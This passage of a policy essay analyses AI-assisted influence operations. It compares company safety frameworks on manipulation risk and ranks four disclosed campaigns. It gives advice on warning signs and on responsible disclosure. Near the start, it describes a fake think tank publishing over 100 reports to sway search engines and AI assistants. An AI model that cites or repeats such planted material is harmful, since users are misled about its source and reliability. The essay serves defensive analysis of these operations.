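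AI products are also becoming channels for influence operations. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm, hired by the Israeli government, invented an American think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Over 100 reports appeared under the institute's name within about a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Such reports can influence people who never read them if a chatbot cites them. Brandt therefore wants AI companies to warn users when little reliable information exists on a subject, as many search engines do.

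Guarding the channels is the best supported of the three approaches for operations like those disclosed so far, because the operations that spread had access to an existing audience and the others did not. The forecast about swarms is a reason to keep checking whether that remains true.

### How company frameworks and EU rules rank the risk

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for before releasing a model. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, included persuasion. The April 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation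 and disinformation as a critical risk". That goes further than OpenAI's own explanation, but the practical change was large because a model's persuasiveness could no longer delay its release under the framework.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published commitments in May 2026 because of the law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and a Californian law, includes the same four, and its definition of harmful manipulation mentions influence operations and election interference.

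OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three, however. For those three, it describes tiers of increasing capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand.

The disclosures partly support this. One Rybar tweet spread and another failed mostly because of the accounts that posted them, which no laboratory test could have predicted. But monitoring covers only people who use OpenAI's services, and it starts after the model is available. A test before release could catch a sudden jump in persuasiveness, for example by comparing each new model with trained human debaters.

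OpenAI's definition of severe harm also makes manipulation less likely to get priority. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Influence operations seldom cause harm through a single incident, so they would rank low on this measure even if they had many readers.

Google went further in September 2025 by adding a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) called the level exploratory and described experiments that randomly assign some people to a baseline without AI, which the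 disclosures lack.

Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if a model reaches the threshold for manipulation, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders. But Google may consider, among other factors, whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This could weaken the threshold considerably, because researchers have already made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one from 2024. The same version introduced lower, "tracked" levels for some other risks, including chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

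The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion. The company wrote that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and it deals with influence operations mainly through its usage rules and threat investigations.

OpenAI gives hacking higher priority than manipulation. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking, which triggered stronger safeguards. It has no equivalent rating for manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework*, but both events that prompted the revision concerned hacking.

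Ranking manipulation below hacking is reasonable on current evidence, because models have been shown to find security flaws, while the measured effects of influence operations are small. But the frameworks rank the abilities of models, so they are little help in deciding which operations to investigate.

### Four operations, ranked four ways

The table ranks four disclosed operations by output, audience, severity for the people targeted, and how much of the work AI did, with 1 as the highest. The last column matters to an AI company deciding which accounts to pursue.

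| Operation | Output | Audience | Severity for targets | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre posts, June 2026 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Seventy-site commercial network | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dark Clark | 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese harassment effort | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The Chinese unit ranks first by number of items published, because one of its members claimed over 50,000 posts, while the French agency published at least 8,913 articles across its seventy sites. Counting words could reverse that order. If a post averages 30 words and an article 400, the unit wrote about 1.5 million words and the agency about 3.6 million. Dark Clark's 60 or so articles and the short comments about electricity bills are too different to rank against each other.

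Dark Clark had the widest audience, thanks to the Peruvian and Polish press. The Chinese unit comes second, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one of the unit's own members, who counted the few posts that drew a response. Even so, that is more engagement than Anthropic observed for most of the French agency's articles.

Ranked by severity, the harassment effort comes first because its operators targeted named people and their families. Dark Clark comes second because its fake recording contained a threat to cut off La Paz's water during protests, and because its organisers deceived their own researchers. The seventy sites misled readers about where their news came from, and the data-centre posts misled them about who was speaking, though the posts often linked to accurate reporting.

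Ranking the operations by AI's share of the work nearly reverses their ranking by audience. The French agency had Claude write or rewrite its news, while Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors. This column shows how much each operation used AI, not how much AI helped it.

Choosing between Dark Clark and the harassment effort requires a value judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that Dark Clark briefly misinformed 200,000 newspaper readers and the Chinese unit silenced 20 critics. Dark Clark would then be worse only if silencing one critic matters less than briefly misleading 10,000 readers. Most people would probably put the harassment first, although it had the smaller audience.

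The data-centre posts rank last of the four for both audience and severity, yet they led to some of the most alarming headlines of the year. An organisation that set its priorities by press coverage would have started with them.

### The price of each mistake

Officials can over-react to influence operations or wait too long for proof. Which mistake is worse depends on the measure they are considering. A measure is worth taking if

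chance of serious harm × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the measure

where the cost includes damage to free speech. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious harm would cost society 100 units. A team of investigators costs 1 unit and a broad law against false political content costs 15, and each would prevent a fifth of the harm. The team is worth having if the chance of serious harm is above 5%, and the law only if it is above 75%. Somebody who puts the chance at 20% should therefore fund the team and oppose the law. Simon and Altay allow that over-reacting to AI may cost less on average than under-reacting, but that average hides large differences between measures.

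Over-reaction usually means broad rules. Simon and Altay warn that sweeping measures against AI misinformation could restrict legitimate speech, and that governments that write such rules also use AI for propaganda. Tech Policy Press noted that the EU commissioner Věra Jourová had compared political deepfakes to "an atomic bomb", whereas the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in 2024. Dramatic warnings can also reduce satisfaction with democracy, and may even encourage more operations. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, suggested on a Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations is one reason so many contractors and governments now run them.

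Waiting has drawbacks that are harder to see. Evidence disappears when platforms remove accounts, and in harassment cases proof may come too late to help. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the targets of an AI campaign may have left public life by the time monitors can tell it from genuine criticism.

Institutions also take time to rebuild. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US government was already cutting back its work on influence campaigns, while Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency, warned of unprecedented speed and scale. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, had closed in December 2024. When X took down a network of Chinese bots in 2026, DiResta cited the case in arguing that the country had dismantled the infrastructure it now needed.

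The proposals by Schroeder and colleagues can be sorted in the same way. An "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities and civil-society groups would pool verified evidence, is cheap and easy to reverse, as are standard persuasion tests for new models and better data access for researchers. Requiring users to prove their identity would do much more harm, because dissidents rely on anonymity and are among the people operators most want to find. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this. They also describe government use of AI agents to counter propaganda as perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure on their list, since a government could turn those agents on its critics.

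### Signs that should raise an operation's priority

| Sign | Why it matters | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators single out named people or act offline | The harm does not depend on an audience | The targets, police, sometimes AI companies |
| An editor, influencer or official repeats the material as true | It now reaches people who trust the source | Anyone |
| Operators pay or employ real people who do not know who is behind the work | Such people give an operation credibility that fake accounts lack | Employees, journalists, AI companies |
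| Fake accounts gain more real followers each than in earlier operations | Agents may be solving the problem of finding an audience | Platforms |
| The false claim appears days before a vote, on a subject with no reliable coverage | Nobody has time to rebut it, and chatbots may repeat it | Fact-checkers, AI companies |
| Few newsrooms or moderation tools work in the target's language | The claim may spread without anyone noticing | Local journalists |

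The number of real followers is the best early warning of a successful swarm. Suppose an operation with 1,000 accounts has 2,000 real followers in total. If a later operation of the same size had 200,000, extra accounts could not explain the gain, and researchers would have good reason to revise their estimates based on past cases. They would still need to check whether the operators had bought old accounts with existing followers, as No Bell's operators apparently did.

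The number of accounts, posts or countries should raise an operation's priority only slightly. Jackson and Hendrix mentioned that X removed a network of 200,000 accounts. A network that large deserves a closer look, but its size doesn't show that it reached an audience.

### Disclosing an operation without inflating it

Publishing a case helps other companies find linked accounts and warns editors about invented contributors. It can also give operators publicity, and Schroeder and colleagues note that some may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion.

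OpenAI's August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, is a good model. It has separate sections on the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity, and the impact, so a reader can see how much of the operation depended on ChatGPT. Its second paragraph describes the audiences as relatively small. The June report on data centres gave equally modest reach figures, but its title did not reflect them.

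The impact section would be clearer, and harder for headline writers to exaggerate, if it separately answered how many real people saw the material, whether there is evidence that it changed anything, and what AI added. For the invented desalination campaign, a company could report that 30 fake residents posted in one Facebook group and that 11 real people shared their posts. It could also say that it had no evidence of anyone changing their mind, and that the firm's staff could have written the posts by hand in a day.

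A company can quote an operator's status report to show how a unit works, but should mark each claimed success as confirmed, contradicted or unknown next to the claim. Journalists can easily leave out a general warning that appears elsewhere in the document.

Disclosures can also harm honest people who share the operators' opinion. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can discredit real users. For example, a resident who opposes a data centre may be called a bot after a report about Chinese posts on electricity bills. A company can reduce this risk by publishing the accounts it has linked to the operation, so anyone can check whether a critic is among them, and by letting people challenge mistakes.

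In harassment cases, investigators should contact the targets before publishing. The targets may need time to protect their relatives, and they may not want strangers to read about the threats. They may also know whether the harassment made them post less, which AI companies and platforms cannot tell from their own records.
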